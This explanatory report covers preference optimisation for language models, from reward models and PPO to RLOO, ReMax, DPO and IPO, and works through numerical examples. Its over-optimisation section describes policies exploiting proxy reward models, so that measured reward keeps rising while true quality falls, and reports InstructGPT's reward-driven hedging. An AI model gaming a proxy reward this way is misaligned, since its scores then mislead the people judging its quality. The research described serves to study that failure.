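# Preference optimisation from PPO to DPO to reference-free methods, and its split into voice training and verifiable-reward reasoning

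## What preference optimisation trains, and the parts it uses

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two replies to the same prompt is better. It comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example replies. Researchers at OpenAI gave it its standard form in two papers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to improve summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to instructions in general and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Both teams trained a scoring network to predict human judgements, then used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to raise the scores of the language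 model's replies. Later methods have the same goal but use fewer networks.

Since late 2024, training with checkable rewards has developed alongside preference optimisation. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so nobody has to judge it. A table in Nathan Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) lists tuning the style of a chat model as the typical use of human feedback and mathematical reasoning as the typical use of checkable rewards. Both kinds of training depend on the probabilities that a language model assigns to text.

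### How a model assigns a probability to a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write it:

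π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy, reinforcement learning's usual name for the model under training. If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the reply's probability is their product, 0.09. These products soon become tiny as replies get longer, so practitioners add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here gives −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely reply. Each extra token can only lower the total, which puts long replies at a disadvantage whatever their quality. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a per-token average, here −0.80, and removes most of that effect.

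Training a model to predict text does not by itself make it answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first stage of training, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, the same base model after further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

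Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the first part of that work. Developers collect prompts with good replies, often written by people, and adjust the model to make those replies more probable. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is the negative log-probability of the example reply:

SFT loss = −log π(example reply | x)

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a small, carefully chosen set of texts. Stiennon and colleagues identify three problems with stopping there. The loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms. The model is trained to put probability on every example, including the poor ones. And when the model writes a reply, it continues from its own earlier words, which may look unlike anything in the examples.

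### Why developers ask for comparisons

Most people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this gap between judging and writing as a core reason why preference data works, and thinks it holds for AI judges as well as human ones. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One reply describes the Apollo program culminating in a successful lunar landing, and the other describes people building a special rocket and coming home safely. Both are accurate, and a labeller can choose between them in a few seconds, while writing the ideal reply would take much longer. Zeng and colleagues note that example replies typically cost more to obtain than preferences. Preferences are still expensive, and Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about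 $500,000.

Each judgement yields a preference pair: a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. "Chosen" means only that the reply was better than the rejected one. The pair can still be useful when both replies are wrong or both are right.

Training on comparisons can also make a model better than the examples it started from. In the summarisation work, labellers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only imitated the references beat them 43% of the time. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters still beat them about 65% of the time after Stiennon and colleagues corrected for the greater length of its summaries. The references were not an especially high standard, since Reddit users had written them to summarise their own posts, but they were the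 same texts the imitating model had learned from.

### Voice, correctness and the tests for each

Preferences matter most when a prompt has no single correct reply. The RLHF Book gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking; a warmer one first acknowledges the stress and then suggests a single practice run. The two replies give nearly the same advice in different voices. Voice means the tone, style and character of a model's writing, as distinct from whether its answers are correct. Layout, such as frequent use of headings and bullet points, is a separate but related matter, and labellers' judgements usually mix the two.

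Research on these methods leans on a handful of standard tests, and they divide along the same line. Two of them measure whether a judge likes the reply:

- **AlpacaEval 2** has a judge model compare a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and reports the share of comparisons won. Because such judges favour long replies, its *length-controlled win rate* is a statistical estimate of what that share would be if the replies were equally long.
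- **Arena-Hard** works in a similar way on 500 harder requests, taken from a public site where users compare chatbots.

The other two have answers that a program can check:

- **GSM8K** is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems in arithmetic.
- **MATH** is a set of 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions.

The strongest current models have little room to improve on GSM8K and MATH, but researchers still use these benchmarks to compare training methods on smaller models.

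### From comparisons to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

People disagree about which reply is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and in the earlier summarisation project the researchers themselves agreed only 73% of the time. A method that learns from such data needs to treat a preference as a probability. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each reply a score r and sets the probability that reply A beats reply B to

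P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%.

The formula can be derived from a model of how a judge chooses. Suppose the judge perceives each reply's true score plus a random error, and picks the reply with the higher total. Zeng and colleagues show that if the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the chance of picking A is exactly the expression above.

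To fit the scores, developers minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen reply leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point, so training pushes hardest on pairs scored in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to fix the zero point by convention, setting the average score of their labellers' own example replies to 0.

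Giving each reply a single score is a strong assumption. Such scores cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift over time, depend on how the question is framed and have many dimensions, which the score reduces to one. This is most damaging for voice. If half of the labellers want the blunt reply to the panicking user and half want the warm one, the best-fitting difference in score is zero, so the fitted model treats the two replies as equally good even though every labeller preferred one of them.

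### The four networks

The full procedure with a reward model uses four networks. All of them usually descend from the same SFT model.

| Network | What it produces | Usual starting point | Changes while the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each possible next token | The SFT model | Yes |
| Reference policy | The same, from a frozen copy | The SFT model | No |
| Reward model | One score for a finished reply | The SFT model with a new output layer | No |
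| Value model (critic) | The reward to expect, given a partly written reply | The reward model | Yes |

The policy is the model that users will eventually talk to, and the other three are used to train it. The reward model scores replies in place of the labellers, who could not read every reply the policy produces during training. It is trained beforehand on preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The reference policy is a copy of the policy from before training, used to measure how far the policy has moved.

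The value model helps identify which tokens in a reply contributed to the reward, since the reward arrives only when the reply is complete and the reply may be several hundred tokens long. It predicts the final reward at each point in the reply, which provides a baseline. If the prediction rises after a certain token, that token probably helped. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value model its own parameters because its early updates could damage the policy if the two shared a network.

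All four models take up memory. In that project the policy, reward model and value model were the same size, so with the reference copy, a run with a 6.7-billion-parameter policy involved about 27 billion parameters in total. Ouyang and colleagues saved memory by using 6-billion-parameter reward models even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because larger reward models could be unstable to train. This memory use explains much of the appeal of later methods, which drop one or more of the four models.

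### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The standard measure of distance between the policy and the reference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For any one reply, take its log-probability under the policy and subtract its log-probability under the reference. The result, the log-ratio, is positive if training has made the reply likelier and negative if it has made it rarer. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over replies that the policy itself writes:

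KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y sampled from π of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has shifted to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and weighting them by the policy's own probabilities gives a KL divergence of 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19. If the policy had not moved, the KL would be 0. Swapping the two models gives 0.22, so KL is not strictly a distance. Real models have too many possible replies to list, so practitioners estimate the average from a sample. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls this quantity the "reverse" KL, while Zeng and colleagues call the same formula "forward".

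Training often subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues say this KL penalty encourages the policy to keep exploring, when it might otherwise settle on one way of replying. They say it also keeps the policy's replies close to those the reward model learned from, since scores for unfamiliar text are unreliable. Some recipes from 2026, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the penalty.

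### Offline and on-policy training

In offline training, the policy learns from a fixed collection of replies that existed before training started. In on-policy training, it learns from new replies that it generates during training. An offline collection may be full of replies that the policy would almost never generate, and making those even rarer does little to correct the mistakes it does make.

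InstructGPT combined offline and on-policy data. Labellers ranked replies collected in advance, mostly from SFT models, and the reward model was trained offline on those rankings. The policy then wrote new replies to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, and the reward model scored them. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* give two senses of "on-policy". The strict sense requires that exactly the current version of the model produce the data, while a looser sense, common in work on preferences, also allows data from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. This report uses the strict sense unless a source uses the looser one.

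### A worked example

One preference pair, with invented numbers, is enough to compare most of the methods. The chosen reply has 10 tokens and the rejected reply has 20. Training is under way, so the policy already differs from the reference.

| | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 10 | 20 |
| Log-probability under the reference | −14 | −20 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −13 | −22 |
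| Log-ratio (policy minus reference) | +1 | −2 |
| Per-token average under the policy | −1.30 | −1.10 |

Both log-ratios have moved in the right direction. The chosen reply is now e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected reply is e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as probable. The chosen reply's log-ratio is therefore 3 higher than the rejected reply's.

The rejected reply, however, has the higher average log-probability per token, at −22/20 = −1.1 against −13/10 = −1.3 for the chosen reply. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.33 and 0.27. The chosen reply has the higher total, −13 against −22, but it also has half as many tokens. A method that scores replies by log-ratio would count this pair as already in the right order, while a method that scores them by per-token average would count it as wrong.

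## Training with a reward model and PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm OpenAI used for its summarisation work and InstructGPT. It adjusts the policy so that replies with higher reward-model scores become more likely.

### Fitting the reward model

Asking for a ranking of several replies is a cheap way to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of four replies contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the pairs from each prompt:

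reward-model loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here r(x, y) is the score for reply y to prompt x. In the worked example, suppose the reward model scores the chosen reply at 1.5 and the rejected reply at 0.5. Any one-point lead gives a preference probability of σ(1) = 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. A two-point lead would cut the loss to 0.13.

Each reply in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the pairs overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (learned its training examples too closely to do well on new ones) in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same update prevented this and saved computation, because the network processed each reply only once.

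To test whether the scores carried over to other people, the team trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training group 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out labellers 69.6% of the time. They could not have done much better, given how often the labellers disagreed with one another.

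### Scoring new replies and subtracting the KL penalty

During reinforcement learning, the training software subtracts the KL penalty from the reward model's score for each reply that the policy samples:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose the policy has written both replies in the worked example, and β is 0.1. The chosen reply has a log-ratio of +1, so its reward falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The rejected reply has a log-ratio of −2, so its reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The penalty raises the reward of any reply that training has made less likely, and here it narrows the gap between the two rewards from 1.0 to 0.7. InstructGPT used a much smaller coefficient of 0.02, which would give rewards of 1.48 and 0.54.

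In practice, the software applies a share of the penalty to each token (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024, *Back to Basics*) but adds the reward model's score only at the reply's last token.

### Estimating advantages with the value model

A reward of 1.4 could be good for one prompt and poor for another. PPO therefore works with the *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than the value model predicted. If the value model predicts 1.0 for this prompt before the policy has written anything, the chosen reply did 0.4 better than expected and the rejected reply did 0.3 worse.

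Since the value model also makes predictions partway through a reply, each token can have its own advantage. The software first computes

δₜ = Rₜ + V(text up to and including token t) − V(text before token t)

where V is the value model's prediction and Rₜ is whatever reward arrives at that token. If the fifth token raises the prediction from 1.0 to 1.2, its δ is 0.2, ignoring its small share of the KL penalty. A method called generalised advantage estimation then adds in the later values, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

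Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ at 0, a token's advantage depends only on the immediate change in prediction, so any error in the value model directly affects the policy's training. With λ at 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the total remaining reward minus the prediction before the token. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, because it depends on everything the policy happened to write afterwards. The value model trains alongside the policy by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

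### The clipped update

Generating replies is slow, so it pays to take several training steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, measure the difference for each token with a probability ratio:

ρₜ = π(token t) / π_old(token t)

The older policy, π_old, is the version that wrote the current batch. It changes with every batch, whereas the reference policy usually stays fixed for the whole run. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

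min(ρₜ × Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

If a token in the chosen reply has an advantage of 0.4, the objective at a ratio of 1.1 is 0.44, and making the token more likely still increases it. At a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped product is 0.52 and the clipped product is 0.48. PPO uses the smaller value, which stays at 0.48 however much more likely the token becomes, so the token no longer contributes a gradient. For a token with an advantage of −0.3, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. If that token's ratio moves in the wrong direction, for example to 1.3, PPO uses the unclipped product, so training can still make the token less likely.

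Clipping is meant to prevent repeated updates on one batch from changing the policy drastically based on a few samples. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. The negative average was due to one task, on which the robot trained without clipping did much worse than a random policy.

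Language models may need PPO's clipping less than the robots in the 2017 tests did. The robots' policies started from random weights, whereas a language model has already learned to put most of its probability on a few sensible tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected under 5% of the loss on average in their runs, and that removing it slightly improved the results. InstructGPT also trained cautiously, splitting each batch of 512 replies into eight parts and using each part only once.

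### InstructGPT

InstructGPT combined these steps. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who did well on a screening test, which included spotting sensitive content and agreeing with the researchers' rankings. The team used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model, then trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

Labellers preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Training the largest policy with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. For this kind of use, pleasing users through preference training took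 far less computation than doing so by making the model larger.

However, these preferences came from a small group. Among the 19 labellers who answered a survey, the largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. Usually only one person labelled each comparison.

The training also damaged some existing skills. Ouyang and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter models on standard benchmarks, without examples in the prompt:

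| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

For the model in the last column, the team mixed text from GPT-3's original training corpus into PPO and also trained the policy to predict that text. This recovered most of the loss in reading comprehension and translation without noticeably changing labellers' preferences. It did little for DROP, where the model was already far below GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning alone.

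The team also tried simply strengthening the KL penalty on the smallest model, raising the coefficient as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. The benchmark losses remained, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty only compares the two models on replies to the training prompts, so it gives little direct protection to skills those prompts never exercise.

### Over-optimisation

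Some of InstructGPT's faults may have come from the reward. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their instructions to labellers, which were to reward humility about uncertain facts. The reward model probably learned to favour hedging in general. A policy trained on a reward model's scores can learn to exaggerate whatever those scores favour.

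Over-optimisation occurs when the measured reward continues to rise after real quality has stopped improving. Tracking it with human judges would take a huge number of labels, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the true, or "gold", standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they used PPO to optimise a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

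At first the two scores rose together. Later the proxy score continued to climb while the gold score peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the gold score's gain:

gold gain = d × (a − b log d)

The constant a describes the early rise and b the later decline. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20, then falls to 0.8 when the divergence reaches 100. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score began to fall only after more optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one.

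Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 replies, a small proxy selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it selected a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (Out of 30,000 it found a passable answer about potholes, so single prompts don't follow the average curve neatly.)

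The researchers mainly attribute the decline to optimisation pushing the policy to produce outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer replies were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

The KL penalty did less to prevent over-optimisation of the reward model than its usual justification suggests. It made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping the run early would have done. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, but the proxy score was higher, so the gap between measured and real quality was wider. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their experiment also does not account for real labellers, who may choose replies that only appear good.

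How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much preference data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they found that

gold gain ∝ √min(log M, K), approximately

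The formula's derivation treats reply quality as random draws from a bell curve. The best of m draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only with the square root of log m, and M comparisons can cover at most 2M replies. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would therefore raise the achievable gain by only about a quarter. The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of the policy's probabilities rather than PPO, so the exact budgets may not carry over.

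### Memory and time

A common rule, which *ZeRO* (2019) sets out, puts the memory for training at 16 bytes per parameter. The weights take 2 bytes and the gradients (the direction in which to change each weight) another 2. The remaining 12 belong to the optimiser, the routine that applies the changes. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) divides those into 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weights and 8 for the running averages of the Adam optimiser. A frozen network needs only the 2 bytes for its weights. For a policy with 7 billion parameters and three other networks of the same size, this gives:

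| Network | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 GB |
| Value model | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference policy | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB |
| **Total** | | **252 GB** |

Supervised fine-tuning needs only the first row. The total excludes activations, the intermediate results a network stores while processing text, so real requirements are higher. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that PPO uses more than three times the memory of supervised fine-tuning. It also reports that LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, can reduce PPO's memory use below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

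PPO is also slow. *OpenRLHF* (2024) reports that generating the replies took about 80% of the training time for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Dropping the value model: RLOO and ReMax

The value model accounts for 112 of the 252 GB, and its main job is to supply a baseline. Several methods get a baseline more cheaply by returning to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. REINFORCE treats the whole reply as one action and adjusts the policy in the direction

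(R(x, y) − baseline) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the reply y more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction when the reward is above the baseline and in the opposite direction when it is below.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several replies to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the *others* as each reply's baseline. If the policy wrote only the two replies in the worked example, the chosen reply would get an advantage of 1.4 − 0.7 = +0.7 and the rejected reply −0.7. Lambert explains that a reply's own reward must be left out so that the baseline is independent of the reply and the estimated direction is correct on average. GRPO, now widely used for mathematics and code, has a very similar baseline.

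ReMax (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has the policy write one extra reply, picking the most probable token at every step, and uses that reply's reward as the baseline, so it needs no value model. Dropping the value model should save 44% of the memory under the 16-byte rule, and Li and colleagues measured a saving of about 46% with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO despite the extra reply, partly because the freed memory allowed larger batches.

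Ahmadian and colleagues found no loss of quality from this simplification. They compared RLOO, using four replies per prompt, with PPO on a summarisation dataset and a dialogue dataset. GPT-4 judged how often each model's replies beat the datasets' own:

| Task and starting model | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 67.6% | 77.9% |
| Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | 29.2% | 43.7% |
| Dialogue, Llama 7B | 32.0% | 64.1% |

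The last row probably exaggerates the difference. PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong. A separate test with PPO supports the general finding more directly. Rewards were highest with λ at 1, where the value model supplies only a baseline, and fell steadily as λ decreased, which gave more weight to the model's predictions for partial replies. When each reply gets a single score at the end, estimating the value of partial replies seems to add more error than it removes.

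*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) describes another way to save memory, which is to train the value model beforehand, then freeze it and train the policy without a reward model. This reduced memory use from 41.4 to 27.5 GB on each of eight GPUs. All of these methods still have to generate new replies throughout training, whereas DPO learns directly from stored preference pairs.

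## Removing the reward model: DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy with an ordinary loss function and no reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the objective that PPO maximises, the reward minus the KL penalty. An exact formula gives the best policy for that objective. Solving it for the reward lets us calculate a reward from any policy, and DPO trains the policy so that this reward fits the labellers' choices.

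### The best policy for a given reward

For each prompt x, the objective is to maximise

average over y sampled from π of [r(x, y) − β × (log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x))]

PPO climbs towards the maximum by trial and error, but the exact solution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reply's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

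Lambert proves the formula by rearranging the objective. Dividing by β and changing the sign turns the task into minimising the average of log π − log π_ref − r/β. By the definition of π*, log π_ref + r/β equals log π* + log Z. The quantity to minimise is therefore

KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

The second term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the minimum is at π = π*.

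Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, with reference probabilities of 0.5 each and rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 1, the first reply's factor is e ≈ 2.7 and the second's is 1, so the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. At β = 0.1, the first factor is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, and the best policy almost never produces the second reply.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁵¹ possible replies that are just ten tokens long.

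### Cancelling the normalising term

Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × [log π*(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which disappears on subtraction. What remains is the *implicit reward*, β times the log-ratio. Putting the policy under training in place of π* in the Bradley–Terry loss gives

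DPO loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of chosen reply − log-ratio of rejected reply])

In the worked example, the log-ratios are +1 for the chosen reply and −2 for the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.2, so the margin is 0.3. The implied probability that a labeller prefers the chosen reply is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is 0.554. At the start of training, the policy and the reference were identical, so both log-ratios were 0, the implied probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693.

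The loss has fallen only a little, even though the chosen reply is already 2.7 times as probable as it was. Predicting the labeller's choice with 95% confidence would require a margin of 3, which means a gap of 30 between the log-ratios. With a smaller β, the policy has to move further from the reference to reach the same margin.

Each training step changes the weights in the direction

β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

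The bracketed term makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected reply less likely. The factor σ(−margin) is the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.43 in the worked example. As in reward-model training, the pairs ranked most wrongly get the most weight. The factor is 0.95 at a margin of −3 and 0.05 at a margin of +3. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

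### Memory and early use

DPO keeps only the policy and the frozen reference, which cuts the memory for a 7-billion-parameter policy from 252 to 126 GB. Lambert points out that the reference's log-probabilities for stored replies never change, so developers can compute them once and then unload the reference. This reduces the memory to 112 GB, the same as supervised fine-tuning. DPO also avoids generating replies during training, PPO's slowest step.

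These savings let many more people experiment with preference training. Lambert recalls that developers first took a short time to find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β then popularised DPO in October 2023, and the developers of Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B all used it or a variant.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

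The first was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so the team could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier's scores. An ideal optimiser with the true reward would have done at least as well as DPO, so the result mostly shows how far PPO fell short of its own objective in practice.

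The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries won about 61% of comparisons with the human-written references, and PPO's won 57%. These results used a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always outputs its most probable token. PPO's results deteriorated much more than DPO's at higher temperatures, which make sampling more random. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

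Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when it was also asked which summary was more concise, but only 47% when it was asked simply which was better. The DPO paper used the first prompt for its main results because GPT-4's judgments under that prompt agreed better with people's overall.

The third task was dialogue, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and about 170,000 conversations collected by Anthropic. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the dataset's preferred replies, and it did about as well as best-of-n sampling with 128 replies. The experiment did not compare DPO directly with PPO. The team tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get better results from it than from the base model.

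### What the derivation assumes

The derivation gives the same policy as reward-model training only if the policy is flexible enough to represent the optimum and training finds it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two methods share an optimum even when people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. The model's failings, such as its inability to represent cyclic preferences, therefore affect both methods alike.

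DPO in practice departs furthest from the theory in the choice of data. In the original method, the reference policy writes both replies and people then compare them. Developers often use public datasets instead, which contain replies from other models. Rafailov and colleagues had to do this for dialogue, and first fine-tuned their reference policy on the replies people preferred to bring it closer to the data.

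Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when the data do not cover every reply. A prompt has three possible replies, but labellers have compared only the first two. The loss then depends only on the ratio between those two probabilities. If the best ratio is 4 to 1, all of these policies fit the data equally well:

| Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 (never compared) |
|---|---|---|
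| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Reply 3 could be nonsense. With PPO, the policy would soon produce it, the reward model would score it, and the KL penalty would apply. Offline DPO gets no score for such a reply. The reward model's score might be wrong, though, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats optimisation outside the coverage of the preference data as the central risk for both methods.

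The theoretical guarantees for DPO weaken for the same reason. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage with the ratio π(y | x) / π_data(y | x), averaged over a policy's replies, where π_data is the model that wrote the dataset. The average is 1 if the two models are identical, and 100 if the policy always gives a reply that appears in only 1% of the data. The bound on DPO's shortfall from the best policy grows with the square root of the largest such average among all the policies the network could represent. This is a worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller.

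### IPO: a target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) to address a problem with near-certain preferences. If everybody prefers reply A to reply B, the Bradley–Terry model can match that 100% preference only with an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy never writes B, however strong the KL penalty set by β.

Preference datasets often contain unanimous labels, even though truly unanimous preferences may be rare. A pair with only one judge always looks unanimous, and even if 80% of people prefer A, three independent judges will all choose A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows. A separate reward model gives some accidental protection against this because in practice it underfits the data and its scores stay finite.

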